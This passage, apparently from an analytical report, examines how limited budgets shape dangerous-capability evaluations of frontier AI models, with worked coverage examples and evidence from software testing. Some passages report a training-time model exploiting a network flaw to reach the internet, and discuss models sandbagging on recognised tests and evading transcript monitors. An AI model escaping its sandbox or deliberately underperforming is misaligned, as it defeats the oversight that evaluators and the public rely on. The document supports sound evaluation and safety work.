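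Outside evaluators can do some of their preparation before the access window opens. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard protocols, which reduce the time spent negotiating terms, and a dedicated liaison at the developer. Evaluators can also go through security checks, sign non-disclosure agreements, and find bugs in the test software by running it on the previous model. Deeper access also saves time. If evaluators can see the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, they can estimate its performance directly instead of sampling many answers. This probably helps more with question sets than with long agent tasks, whose outcomes depend on thousands of successive choices.

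### Testing earlier checkpoints

A slow evaluation can begin weeks before the final model exists if it is run on a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for testing checkpoints when the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release, so some evidence has to exist well before launch.

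If a checkpoint helps novices in the laboratory, the final model almost certainly can too, unless later training removed the ability, so the evaluator can begin planning safeguards. A failure is harder to carry over to the final model, because further training may still add the capability. The evaluator then needs a comparison of the two versions that takes little time or compute, such as running the biology questions and a few laboratory-planning tasks on both. Similar scores support applying the trial's result to the final model, while a clearly higher score for the final model means that the trial tested a weaker model.

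An early checkpoint may differ greatly from the final model, but waiting for a later one may leave too little time for the long trial. A developer could run the long trial on an early checkpoint and the automated tests on every later one. SecureBio's testers worked on what they called a "representative launch candidate", which reduces the difference from the final model but may not eliminate it.

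### Reusing a previous model's results

If no version of the new model can go through a long evaluation in time, the evaluator may have to rely on results from its predecessor. This requires a stated margin for how much the new model could have improved. One simple method uses the change on a cheap test:

cautious estimate = last measured score + *k* × (rise on the cheap test) + margin

Here *k* is the largest rise in score on the more resource-intensive test that past models have shown for each point gained on the less intensive one. Suppose the last model to attempt the simulated network scored 30% there and 50% on the vulnerability tasks, and the threshold corresponds to 60% on the network. The new model scores 60% on the vulnerability tasks, and *k* is 1.5. With a margin of 10 points, the cautious estimate is 30 + 15 + 10 = 55%, which is below the threshold, so the evaluator can postpone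 the network evaluation.

If the next model scores 70% on the vulnerability tasks, the estimate becomes 30 + 30 + 10 = 70%, and the evaluator must run the network evaluation. The evaluator measures both rises from the last model that attempted the network evaluation. Copying the 30% into the second model's record and measuring the next rise from that model would give an estimate of 55% again. Repeating this mistake could postpone the evaluation indefinitely while the models kept improving.

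Margins of this kind assume that progress is fairly smooth, and Zero Energy shows why that assumption is risky. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and a margin drawn from Sol's results would probably have been far too small for Astra. OpenAI released Sol to a limited group in late June 2026 and was evaluating Astra by early August. Reusing an earlier model's results is therefore hardest to justify when the new model was trained with a new method or improves sharply on several tests at once.

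Reusing evaluation results is safer when the tested model is stronger than the new one. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes, compresses or trains from one that did not cross the High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. The case for reuse is weakest for fine-tuned models, since training on new material can add skills the original lacked. A shared name is also poor evidence of shared capability. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not, so Sol's results could not have been used for Astra.

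A new setting can matter as much as a new model. In 2025 OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which does more computation in parallel for each answer, because it considered the results for the standard thinking model strong proxies. That may have been reasonable, but extra computation sometimes raises success rates substantially. If a setting gave a model eight independent attempts at a task it solves 5% of the time, and the model could recognise a correct solution, its success rate would rise to 34%. Running the pro setting on a few of the hardest tasks would have tested OpenAI's assumption with little compute.

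### Shortened and interrupted testing

The forum post on the Preparedness Framework claims that OpenAI has rushed evaluations to finish them before deployment without delaying the launch, but it gives no details. The author would prefer a safety buffer to squeezing every test into the days before release. A buffer suits a model that users reach through the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict or withdraw it if a later test finds a problem, but it doesn't suit a model whose weights anyone can download.

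OpenAI gave a different explanation for the faster pace in 2025, saying that a growing automated suite could keep up with frequent releases. In November 2026, it described a slower approach, in which it pauses internal training or holds back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledged that the new requirements delay releases.

Some outside evaluators are also getting longer access. That month OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the access can include checkpoints, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo will have six people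 inside the company for four months, compared with less than a week for its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they are not equivalent to that earlier work and do not replace dangerous-capability evaluations of each new model.

Testing can also stop altogether. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the network's configuration and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account, says the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The halt covered about eight working days, which would have stretched the example's 19-day timetable to 27. An evaluator with a 20-day window would have had to drop tests or ask for an extension.

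A short halt that affects only one risk category is easier to absorb. Suppose the evaluator can't run any cyber evaluations for the first eight days. Team 2 can do the sabotage and replication tests first, which takes 11 days, then run the simulated network and still finish on day 19.

Waiting is risky if nobody knows how long the halt will last. When Team 2 finishes the other tests on day 11, nine days remain, too few for the AI research tasks (E), which take ten. If the halt then continues, the evaluator will have completed only A, F, G and H, with a total weight of 13. Replacing the simulated network with E at the start would have raised the total to 17, but the evaluator would have given up on testing cyber capability even if the halt ended the next day.

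## What is lost as the budget shrinks

Early budget cuts look harmless because total coverage falls slowly at first and does not show which pathways have been dropped. In the example table, laboratory uplift is one of the two most important pathways and takes by far the most resources to test. It is no longer part of the best possible selection once the budget falls about 15% below what covering every pathway requires.

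### The example at six budgets

The table below gives the exact best selection at each budget. As before, A is the biology questions, B the uplift trial, C the vulnerability tasks, D the simulated network, E the AI research tasks, F replication, G the manipulation trial and H sabotage.

| Budget | Best selection | Cost | Weight covered | Laboratory uplift (5) | Network attack (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
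| 205 | B, D, E, F, G, H | 205 | 30 | ✓ | ✓ |
| 175 | B, D, F, G, H | 175 | 26 | ✓ | ✓ |
| 150 | A, D, E, F, G, H | 127 | 25 | | ✓ |
| 100 | A, D, F, G, H | 97 | 21 | | ✓ |
| 50 | A, C, F, G | 47 | 12 | | |
| 20 | A, C | 12 | 6 | | |

Cutting the budget from 205 to 150 (27%) reduces the covered weight by only 17%. All the lost weight is laboratory uplift, because the best selection includes the uplift trial only when the budget is at least 175.

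With a budget of 174 units, the best selection is still the one that uses 127. It leaves 47 units unused and does not test laboratory uplift. B, D, F and H would together use 160 units and test both of the pathways with a weight of 5. But they cover a total of 24, one less than the best selection, so the solver does not select them. Similarly, with a budget of 50, A and D would use 42 units and test the network attack, but they cover 11 and the best selection covers 12.

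The best selection can even lose a severe pathway when the budget grows. With 62 units, it is A, D and F, which covers 15 and includes the network attack. With 67 units, it is A, C, F, G and H, which covers 16 but omits the network attack. The simulated network is part of every best selection only from 77 units up.

The weights are too rough for a one-unit difference to be meaningful, so it is worth having the solver list every selection within a unit or two of the best and checking which of them test the pathways with the largest weights.

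### Why a better algorithm does not help

Greedy selection partly explains why the uplift trial is missing, but only at high budgets. It picks the other seven evaluations first, which together use 137 of the budget, and the trial needs another 80. An evaluator using greedy selection would therefore not run the trial on any budget below 217, although an exact solver would include it from 175 upward.

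Below a budget of 175 units, a perfect solver leaves the trial out too. Replacing the biology questions with the trial uses 78 more units and adds a weight of 5, or 0.064 per unit. The AI research tasks and the manipulation trial each add 0.133 per unit. Maximising covered weight on a limited budget means dropping whatever adds the least weight per unit, however severe the risk. The number of units needed depends on how difficult the risk is to test, and work with volunteers, laboratories or very long tasks uses many units whether or not the harm is catastrophic.

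### Heavier weights, requirements and reserves

An evaluator who finds this unacceptable might first raise the weight of laboratory uplift. At a budget of 150, the trial enters the best selection once that weight passes 9. At 100, the weight must pass 14, and below 80 no weight is high enough because the trial alone exceeds the budget. Raising the weight is right if 5 was too low, but an evaluator who keeps raising it until the trial is selected is fitting the weight to a result they have already chosen. A weight of 15 implies that leaving laboratory uplift untested is more than seven times as bad as leaving manipulation untested, and the evaluator should be willing to defend that claim at every budget.

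It is more honest to make the pathway mandatory and see what the requirement costs:

| Budget | Best weight, no requirement | Laboratory uplift required | Laboratory uplift and network attack required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 150 | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| 100 | 21 | 12 | Impossible |
| 50 | 12 | Impossible | Impossible |

With a budget of 150, requiring only the uplift trial pushes the simulated network out of the best selection, so the evaluator covers one severe pathway but loses coverage of the other. Requiring both means giving up only one more unit. With a budget of 100, the uplift trial displaces so much else that requiring it for every model is hard to justify.

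An evaluator can also reserve part of each budget for resource-intensive evaluations. The reserve has to carry over between models, since 20% of a budget of 100 units is a quarter of what an uplift trial needs. Suppose the evaluator has 100 units per release and sets aside 20 each time. For each of the first three releases, the remaining 80 units cover a weight of 17, with either replication or sabotage left out. On the fourth, the 80 reserved units go to the uplift trial and the other 80 go to D, F and H, for a total weight of 24. Over the four releases, the covered weights add up to 75, compared with 84 without the reserve. In return, one model in four gets an uplift trial, and every model is still tested on the simulated network.

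By the coverage formula, this is a loss of 9 units. But the formula treats each release separately and leaves out the value of knowing roughly how much recent models help novices. A reserve seems the best of these remedies for an evaluator with a steady stream of models, provided the organisation lets unspent money carry over. It does not help an evaluator who gets one small grant to test one model.

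### When the hardest tasks go first

The sweep keeps or drops each evaluation whole, but evaluators also save money by dropping tasks within an evaluation, and the longest tasks cost the most. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how such cuts affect detection lag, the time between a model crossing a capability threshold and the evaluations showing it.

The simulation bases its models' abilities on METR's data, in which the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled roughly every seven months. It introduces a more capable model every three months from 2025 to 2030. In the same data, a model's attempt at a task costs about twice as much when the task takes a person twice as long. A full evaluation ranges from tasks the current model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time, with the same number of tasks for each doubling in length.

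When the money runs short, the simulated evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. If *f* is the fraction of the full budget that remains, Bova's cost formula then reduces to

longest remaining task = shortest task + *f* × (original longest task − shortest task)

Suppose the full evaluation has tasks of 1 to 256 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and each task uses budget in proportion to its length. If the evaluator runs the shortest tasks first, half the budget covers tasks of up to 128.5 hours, and a tenth covers tasks of up to 26.5 hours. That tenth still covers about 59% of the tasks, so the share of tasks run greatly understates the loss of the longer ones.

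The effect of a smaller budget on detection depends on how the evaluator scores the results. One method, which METR uses, fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Bova set the threshold for this method at 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days of work. The other method adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. It is meant to resemble the common practice of reporting the share of tasks solved.

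An invented example with five levels, weighted 1 to 5, shows why the weighted score is fragile. A model at the threshold succeeds on 100%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the tasks at the five levels, so its score is

1 + 1.8 + 2.1 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 6.6

The evaluator therefore sets the alarm at 6.6. If the hardest level no longer fits the budget, the same model scores 6.1, and the alarm sounds only once a later model does better. If the two hardest levels are dropped, even a perfect model scores only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the alarm never sounds. A logistic curve drawn through the results at levels 2 and 3 would still have its halfway point at about level 3.6, close to the 3.5 from the full set.

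The simulation showed the same pattern. The fitted curve detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late, and as the budget shrank it became more likely to miss the crossing for the entire simulated period.

This comparison favours the fitted curve because the simulated models follow the same type of curve that the method fits. Bova also gave every model the same slope for simplicity, although the slopes in METR's data vary a good deal. A real model might do well on tasks of up to a day but fail at longer ones for a new reason, such as losing track of its plan, and the curve would then overstate its ability. If the model's success rate instead levelled off at long durations, the curve would understate its ability. Fitting a curve is still better than leaving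 the alarm at a score that the shortened suite can't reach, but an extrapolated result deserves less confidence than one from tasks near the threshold.

Real suites can lack hard tasks in this way. METR said in 2026 that only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Five tasks are too few to measure a model's success rate on such work precisely. If a model completed three of them, and the tasks were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

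### Testing near the frontier and beyond the threshold

Evaluators must also decide where on the scale of danger to concentrate their tests. The earlier model by Bova and colleagues gives each part of its danger scale, which here runs from 0 to 10, a sensitivity, the rate at which tests there detect a capability that the model has. The chance of never noticing that models have crossed a threshold *y*\* depends on the total sensitivity between the threshold and the top of the scale:

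chance of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), from *y*\* to 10

The formula omits sensitivity below the threshold because only tests above the threshold can show that a model has crossed it, and only once models are capable enough to pass them.

Bova and colleagues compare a strong and a weak testing programme with the threshold at 5. Their results correspond to sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5. They then let sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if the evaluator could not afford to build tests for greater dangers:

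| Testing programme | Chance of a miss, strong tests | Chance of a miss, weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Even testing up to level 10 | Almost 0% | 8% |
| Little testing above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| The same, with the threshold also above level 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

With little testing above level 6, the result for strong tests is exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 9%. Halving the sensitivity everywhere above the threshold would raise the result to exp(−1.2), or 30%.

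Average detection lag can hide such a deterioration because it includes only the crossings that the tests eventually detect. When testing thins out above level 6, the expected lag for the weak programme falls from 1.5 to 1.27 time steps, even though the programme now misses 41% of crossings. Evaluators who report a lag should also report the chance of a complete miss.

Moving all the effort to the most severe dangers delays the detection of a threshold crossing. If sensitivity is low up to level 6 and high beyond it, detection comes about one step later, and until then the evaluator badly underestimates how dangerous models have become. Bova and colleagues point out that harm might occur below the threshold, and that governments and developers need time to prepare for a crossing. Governments and developers might even cut funding for tests because they see no sign of danger.

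Testing only near the estimated frontier, the level that current models seem to have reached, has a different problem, which is that errors grow over time. The estimate tends to be too low, so the evaluator aims the next tests too low as well. Bova and colleagues therefore advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They give no ratio, their numbers are only illustrative, and they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to infer.

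Another simulation has the budget shrink over the years, as competition pushes developers to spend less on new tests. Estimates of danger at first become more accurate, because the early tests are still ahead of the models. Then the models overtake the tests, and the estimates fall far behind the actual danger just past the threshold. Accurate estimates in the early years would give little warning of this. Postponing the investment would not solve the problem, because the evaluator would have to build more tests in less time and would know less about what they should target.

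### What happened when programmers cut their test suites

Nobody seems to have measured how many dangerous capabilities a reduced set of evaluations misses. The closest evidence comes from software engineering. A large program may have thousands of automated tests, and running them all after every change is slow. Test-suite reduction removes tests that are redundant by some measure, usually code coverage, which is the share of the program's code that the tests run. Choosing which tests to keep is again a set cover problem, with lines of code in place of risk pathways.

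Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (1998), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization on the Fault Detection*, reduced 1,000 test suites while preserving their coverage. More than half lost over 50% of their ability to detect faults, and some lost all of it. Wong, Horgan, London and Mathur had earlier found almost no loss on ten Unix programs. In their highest-coverage suites, removing 44% of the tests reduced fault detection by 1.45%.

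The difficulty of the faults probably explains part of this disagreement. Every fault in the study by Rothermel and colleagues was detectable by fewer than a quarter of the tests, while only 41% of the faults in the Unix study were that hard to detect. Some of the Unix suites also contained a few tests that detected nearly all the faults. A dangerous capability that shows up only in a long task with good elicitation is more like a hard-to-detect fault, so the pessimistic result from Rothermel and colleagues seems the better guide.

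Reducing a test suite by coverage still preserves more fault detection than cutting it at random. In later work by Rothermel and colleagues on a larger program, suites reduced by coverage lost 8.9% of their fault detection on average, while suites cut to the same size at random lost 18.1%.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether high coverage indicates a good suite. They generated 31,000 suites for five Java programs by choosing tests at random, and measured effectiveness by the share of small deliberate errors that each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage generally caught more errors, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was only low to moderate. For one program, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero.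 For another it remained between 0.46 and 0.85 on one measure of effectiveness, so coverage was sometimes informative. Stricter definitions of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than simple ones.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, reports a more favourable result. Across many open-source projects, the share of statements that a suite runs was the best predictor of how many deliberately inserted errors it catches. That study compares suites from different projects, one per project, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes compare many suites for the same program. An evaluator choosing between two selections with the same budget is making the second kind of comparison, for which coverage is less reliable. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find neglected parts of a program and not as a target, which is sensible advice for pathway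 coverage too.

The most realistic evidence comes from failures that occurred in practice. In *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) studied 1,478 failed builds from 32 projects, where a build is one attempt to assemble and test a new version of a program. They reduced each project's test suite at an early date, keeping about half of the tests on average, and then checked which later failures the smaller suite would have missed.

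When first reduced, the smaller suites missed an average of only 2.7% of the deliberate errors that the original suites caught. They did much worse in later builds, missing at least one fault in 9.5% to 52.2% of failed builds, depending on the reduction method and on how many separate faults lay behind each set of failed tests. The initial loss predicted later losses poorly. A suite's record of past misses predicted them better, but still not well.

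Shi and colleagues also calculated that a suite containing only the tests that later failed would have been about a fifth of the original size and missed nothing. Most of the tests were unnecessary, but nobody could have known beforehand which ones. Similarly, an evaluator who looks back over several models and finds that half the evaluations never changed a decision cannot tell from that record which evaluations the next model will make necessary.

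Some cuts work well in software testing. *Optimization of automated and manual software tests* (2024) examined 2,622 real failures at five companies and found that optimised automated suites detected 80% of failures on average while reducing running time by 66%. This may be an excellent trade-off for a company that can fix the remaining bugs later. Missing a fifth of dangerous capabilities would be much harder to accept, especially if the developer has already published the model's weights.

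### Risks that nobody listed

Reduced suites miss faults partly because a test can catch errors that its coverage mark does not record. Two tests may run the same lines with different inputs, and only one may trigger the bug. The coverage table has the same weakness. At a budget of 205, the solver drops the biology questions and the vulnerability tasks because B and D test the same pathways. But the biology questions might have revealed alarming knowledge about a toxin, for which the table has no row.

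Gekker and colleagues accept that evaluators often cannot list every threat in advance, and recommend refining the list as the suite develops. That requires some evaluations that can reveal unlisted threats. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight evaluations has a 5% chance of revealing a serious risk missing from the table, independently of the others. Running all eight gives a 34% chance of finding at least one such risk. The best selection for a budget of 100 has five evaluations and gives a 23% chance, while the best for a budget of 20 has two and gives 10%. Coverage would not measure this loss, because these risks are not in the table.

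Expert red-teaming is more likely than a fixed set of questions to reveal a risk that evaluators haven't listed. But it tends to fill few cells in a coverage table for the share of the budget it uses, so evaluators cut it early when the budget is tight.

Combinations of capabilities are also easy to miss. Bova and colleagues note that several dangerous capabilities together may be more severe than the same level of each separately. A model with moderate skill at finding vulnerabilities, manipulating staff and copying itself might be below the threshold in all three rows but still be able to carry out an attack that combines these skills. Running every evaluation in the example would not test for that attack unless the table has a row for it.

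### When the selection becomes known

A small set of evaluations that stays the same from model to model also becomes less useful as developers and models adapt to it, because the adaptation can make results too high or too low. For example, the evaluator will overestimate a model that remembers the tasks from its training data. Gekker and colleagues point out that keeping a task out of that data is not enough when the model can search the internet for a published solution.

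Underestimates are more dangerous. A developer that sees its model do something alarming in a test will probably train it not to do so again. Bova and colleagues warn that this can produce models whose capabilities are similar but harder to detect. A more capable model may also recognise a familiar test and deliberately underperform. In both cases the scores improve from one release to the next, and people may conclude that models are becoming safer when they are becoming more dangerous.

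A large pool of tasks makes an evaluation much harder to adapt to. Suppose a model can complete half of all tasks of some kind, and the evaluator uses the same 20 every time. If the developer's training suppresses the model's success on those 20 but on no others, the next score is zero. If the evaluator instead draws 20 tasks at random from a pool of 100 for each model, about 4 of the next 20 will have been used before, and the expected score falls only from 50% to 40%. Running the tests costs the same either way, but the evaluator must pay to build five times as many tasks, so a tight budget for building tests leaves the evaluator more exposed to adaptation.

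A developer that can predict which evaluations will be skipped also has less reason to look for problems in those areas itself. If it knows that an outside evaluator has 50 units, and has seen the coverage table, it can work out that the evaluator will run neither the uplift trial nor the simulated network. The evaluator can make its selection less predictable without losing coverage. At a budget of 50, replication and sabotage are interchangeable in the best selection, so the evaluator can choose between them at random for each model and keep the choice secret until testing starts. Running A and D on an occasional model, chosen at random, would reduce covered weight by one unit but leave the developer unsure whether its next model will be tested on the simulated network. The evaluator can't create the same uncertainty about the uplift trial, because the trial needs more than the whole budget.

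## Checking the selection and acting on what was not tested

Before relying on a selection, an evaluator can compare it with past results, check how easily it changes and what happens if a test breaks, and occasionally run the evaluations it leaves out. The first three checks need little more than old records and a solver. When a severe pathway remains untested, someone must also decide whether and how to release the model.

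### Replaying the selection on earlier models

In a replay, the evaluator takes earlier models that went through the full set, keeps only the results of the selected evaluations, and counts the threshold crossings that the selection would have missed. Suppose the eight evaluations in the example found four crossings among six earlier models, one each in biology knowledge, vulnerability discovery, network attack and AI research automation. The best selection for a budget of 100 (A, D, F, G and H) would have missed only the crossing in AI research automation, and the greedy selection (A, C, E, F, G and H) only the one in network attack. Both miss one crossing in four, so the replay gives no reason to prefer either. With only four crossings, the 95% confidence interval for each miss rate runs from about 1% to 81%.

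A replay with no misses can also be weak evidence. If the selection catches all *n* past crossings, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the formula used earlier for failed trials. With three crossings, the bound is 63%. Ruling out a miss rate of 10% or more takes 29 crossings, all caught, and few developers, if any, have seen that many.

The evaluator must also avoid choosing the tests with hindsight. Smola judges selections on models that were not used to choose them, and a replay needs the same separation. If someone gives AI research a high weight because an earlier model crossed the AI research threshold, a replay on that model will show that the selected tests catch the crossing.

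Old records can be wrong as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by DNA synthesis companies. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, a generally stronger model, succeeded for none. Anthropic believes its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. A replay using that score could count a capable model as safe. Even with perfect records, a replay compares the selection only with the full set, so it can't reveal crossings that the full set missed.

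### Varying the table

In a sensitivity check, the evaluator raises and lowers each weight by one, re-solves the problem after each change, and records the result. This is a systematic version of the three small changes tried earlier. In the example, 14 of the 16 changes leave the selection as it was. The other two, lowering the network attack weight to 4 or raising the AI research automation weight to 5, make the original selection tie with the greedy one.

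Those two weights can also both be wrong at once. If each is equally likely to be right, too high by one or too low by one, there are nine equally likely combinations. The selection remains the best in six, ties for best in two and is beaten in one. Experts who are short of time should therefore discuss these two weights before the other six.

An error that affects every cost estimate matters more than an error in just one. If every evaluation costs 10% more than planned, the best selection becomes A, D, F and H, which covers a weight of 19 and omits the manipulation trial. A developer that must assess manipulation under the EU's code would want to know this before spending the money.

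The evaluator should also remove doubtful coverage marks one at a time. If past models have crossed few thresholds, the evaluator has little evidence for how far to vary the weights, so the ranges it chooses are also judgements.

### Removing one evaluation at a time

The example selection tests six pathways, each of which depends on a single evaluation. The table below gives the consequences of losing each evaluation, assuming the evaluator learns of the loss before spending any money on it.

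| Evaluation lost | Pathways that lose their only test | Best selection without it | Weight covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Biology knowledge | D, F, G, H | 18 |
| D | Vulnerability discovery, network attack | A, C, E, F, G, H | 20 |
| F | Replication | A, D, E, H | 19 |
| G | Manipulation | A, D, F, H (tied with two others) | 19 |
| H | Sabotage | A, D, E, F | 19 |

No replacement that fits the budget tests the network attack, so losing D may matter more than its weight suggests, even though C and E make up almost all of the lost weight. The evaluator should therefore read the second column before the last one.

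Evaluations sometimes fail to run as planned. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), infrastructure problems limited the company to 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of breaking into web applications. In a worse case, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product apparently changed its behaviour while SecureBio was testing it and began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations. On the affected questions it scored below an older model, o3. An evaluator with no second test of that pathway might have taken the low score as an accurate measure of the product's capability.

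Removing evaluations on paper shows which pathways depend on a single test, but not whether a second test would fail for the same reason. To learn that, a developer needs past cases in which one test detected a capability and another missed it, and a developer with few threshold crossings will have few such cases.

### Running excluded evaluations at random

The most direct check is to run some of the evaluations that the selection leaves out. If the evaluator runs the AI research tasks (E) on each new model with a probability of one in five, this adds an average of 6 units per model to the budget. If one model crosses the threshold and all its successors remain above it, the chance that E is run on at least one of the first three models above the threshold is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. Over the first ten, the chance rises to 89%.

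Audits have to be chosen at random. Evaluators who audit only the models that worry them will find more dangerous capabilities per audit, but they can't use the results to estimate how often the selection of evaluations misses something. Auditing only at convenient times could make the estimate too low. An outside party could make the random choice.

After 20 models, the evaluator would have run only about four audits. If all four found nothing, the true rate of missed capabilities could still be as high as 53%. A single positive result is much more useful because it reveals a gap and gives the evaluator a reason to change the selection.

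Anthropic has used random sampling in a related check. In an account quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it describes drawing 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability evaluations and having a model look for sandbagging or refusals. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of transcripts, but the grading model still has to recognise it. He objects that the method depends on the tested model revealing in its visible reasoning that it is holding back, which he expects to fail when it matters most.

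### What the report should disclose

As well as the coverage figure, whoever decides on the release needs to know:

- the status of each pathway: tested, tested only by a screen, tested without a clear result, or untested
- the cost of each evaluation and its depth, including attempts, token limits, elicitation and any tasks left out
- who chose the evaluations and who set the budget
- whether they fixed the selection, the pass marks and the rules for stopping before they saw results

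In the example, such a report would list AI research automation as untested. It would list laboratory uplift as screened only if the biology questions had cleared the model. If they had flagged the model, laboratory uplift would be untested, and there would be a specific reason for concern.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, reports in-depth testing, with 16 attempts at each professional hacking challenge and at each of 15 simulated-network scenarios. It also explains what each type of test leaves out. A scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once, so 16 failures rule out only success rates above about 17%, which isn't enough to show that an attack won't work.

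The card gives less information about selection. An outside company, Irregular, tested the model on "a subset" of its own suite, but its account in the card does not give the subset's size or the reason for choosing it. SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent shows that a short explanation can cover both. Its testers picked 15 hard virology questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and ten easier questions as controls.

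In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic discloses that it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, with no expert red-teaming, uplift trials or other work with human participants. It did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons and relied instead on automated biology tests, an organic chemistry test and earlier findings about Mythos Preview. Anthropic justifies these omissions by arguing that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which had gone through the full suite.

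The overall scores support this, since Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did better on one. But it did better on two of the automated weapons-related evaluations. One was the DNA screening test with the faulty script. The other asked models to predict how well RNA sequences function, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic then added an analysis limited to the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

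The new measure is sensible because a designer would develop only the most promising sequences. But Anthropic says it added the analysis in response to the higher score, so it deserves less weight than a measure fixed beforehand. This criticism is possible because Anthropic disclosed its reason and also reported the original scores.

Some tests produce no usable answer, and a report should say so. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic classed a test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns as inconclusive. A version of the model without safeguards had scored in the range associated with a manipulation threshold, but the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Listing this pathway only as "tested" would have misled readers, whether they took it to mean that the model had the capability or that it lacked it.

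### Three choices for an untested severe pathway

If a severe pathway remains untested, the organisation can increase the budget, delay or limit the release, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold and apply the safeguards for it. More money helps only if there is also time to run the test. In the example, raising the budget from 100 to 175 pays for the uplift trial, but the trial still takes 80 working days.

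Limiting a release to vetted users reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, which helps address the risks of laboratory uplift and cyberattacks. It does much less to address the risk of AI research automation, because that risk can arise from the developer's own use of the model.

The case for assuming a crossing is partly one of cost. Let *t* be the cost of a test, *s* the cost of the safeguards (including the inconvenience to legitimate users) and *p* the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Applying the safeguards at once costs *s*. Testing first costs *t*, plus *s* if the test finds a crossing, or *t* + *ps* on average. Skipping the test is therefore cheaper when

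*s* < *t* / (1 − *p*)

In the earlier screening example, 18 of the 30 models flagged by the biology questions had the dangerous capability, so *p* is 0.6 for a flagged model. If the uplift trial costs 80, applying the safeguards immediately is cheaper than running the trial first when the safeguards cost less than 200. For a model that the screen cleared, *p* is about 0.03 and the limit falls to 82. The formula assumes a perfect test and no cost for delay, and correcting either assumption makes immediate safeguards more attractive.

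### How OpenAI and Anthropic assume a crossing

OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several minor improvements could together carry a model across it. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They judged that it could substantially help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without these safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI soon used the same reasoning for gpt-5-thinking.

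In February 2026, OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model passed three tests, which covered professional hacking challenges, consistent exploitation of web applications and attacks on simulated networks. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of them. OpenAI calls passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in another test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability and applied the safeguards.

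Anthropic took a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, and filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires the stricter protections unless the company can show that a model is far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 had performed clearly better than its predecessor in tests. It left open removing or adjusting the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

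By 2026, Anthropic was applying CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier. CB-1 is its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and concerns helping people with basic technical training to make known types of these weapons.

### What precaution saves and what it leaves unknown

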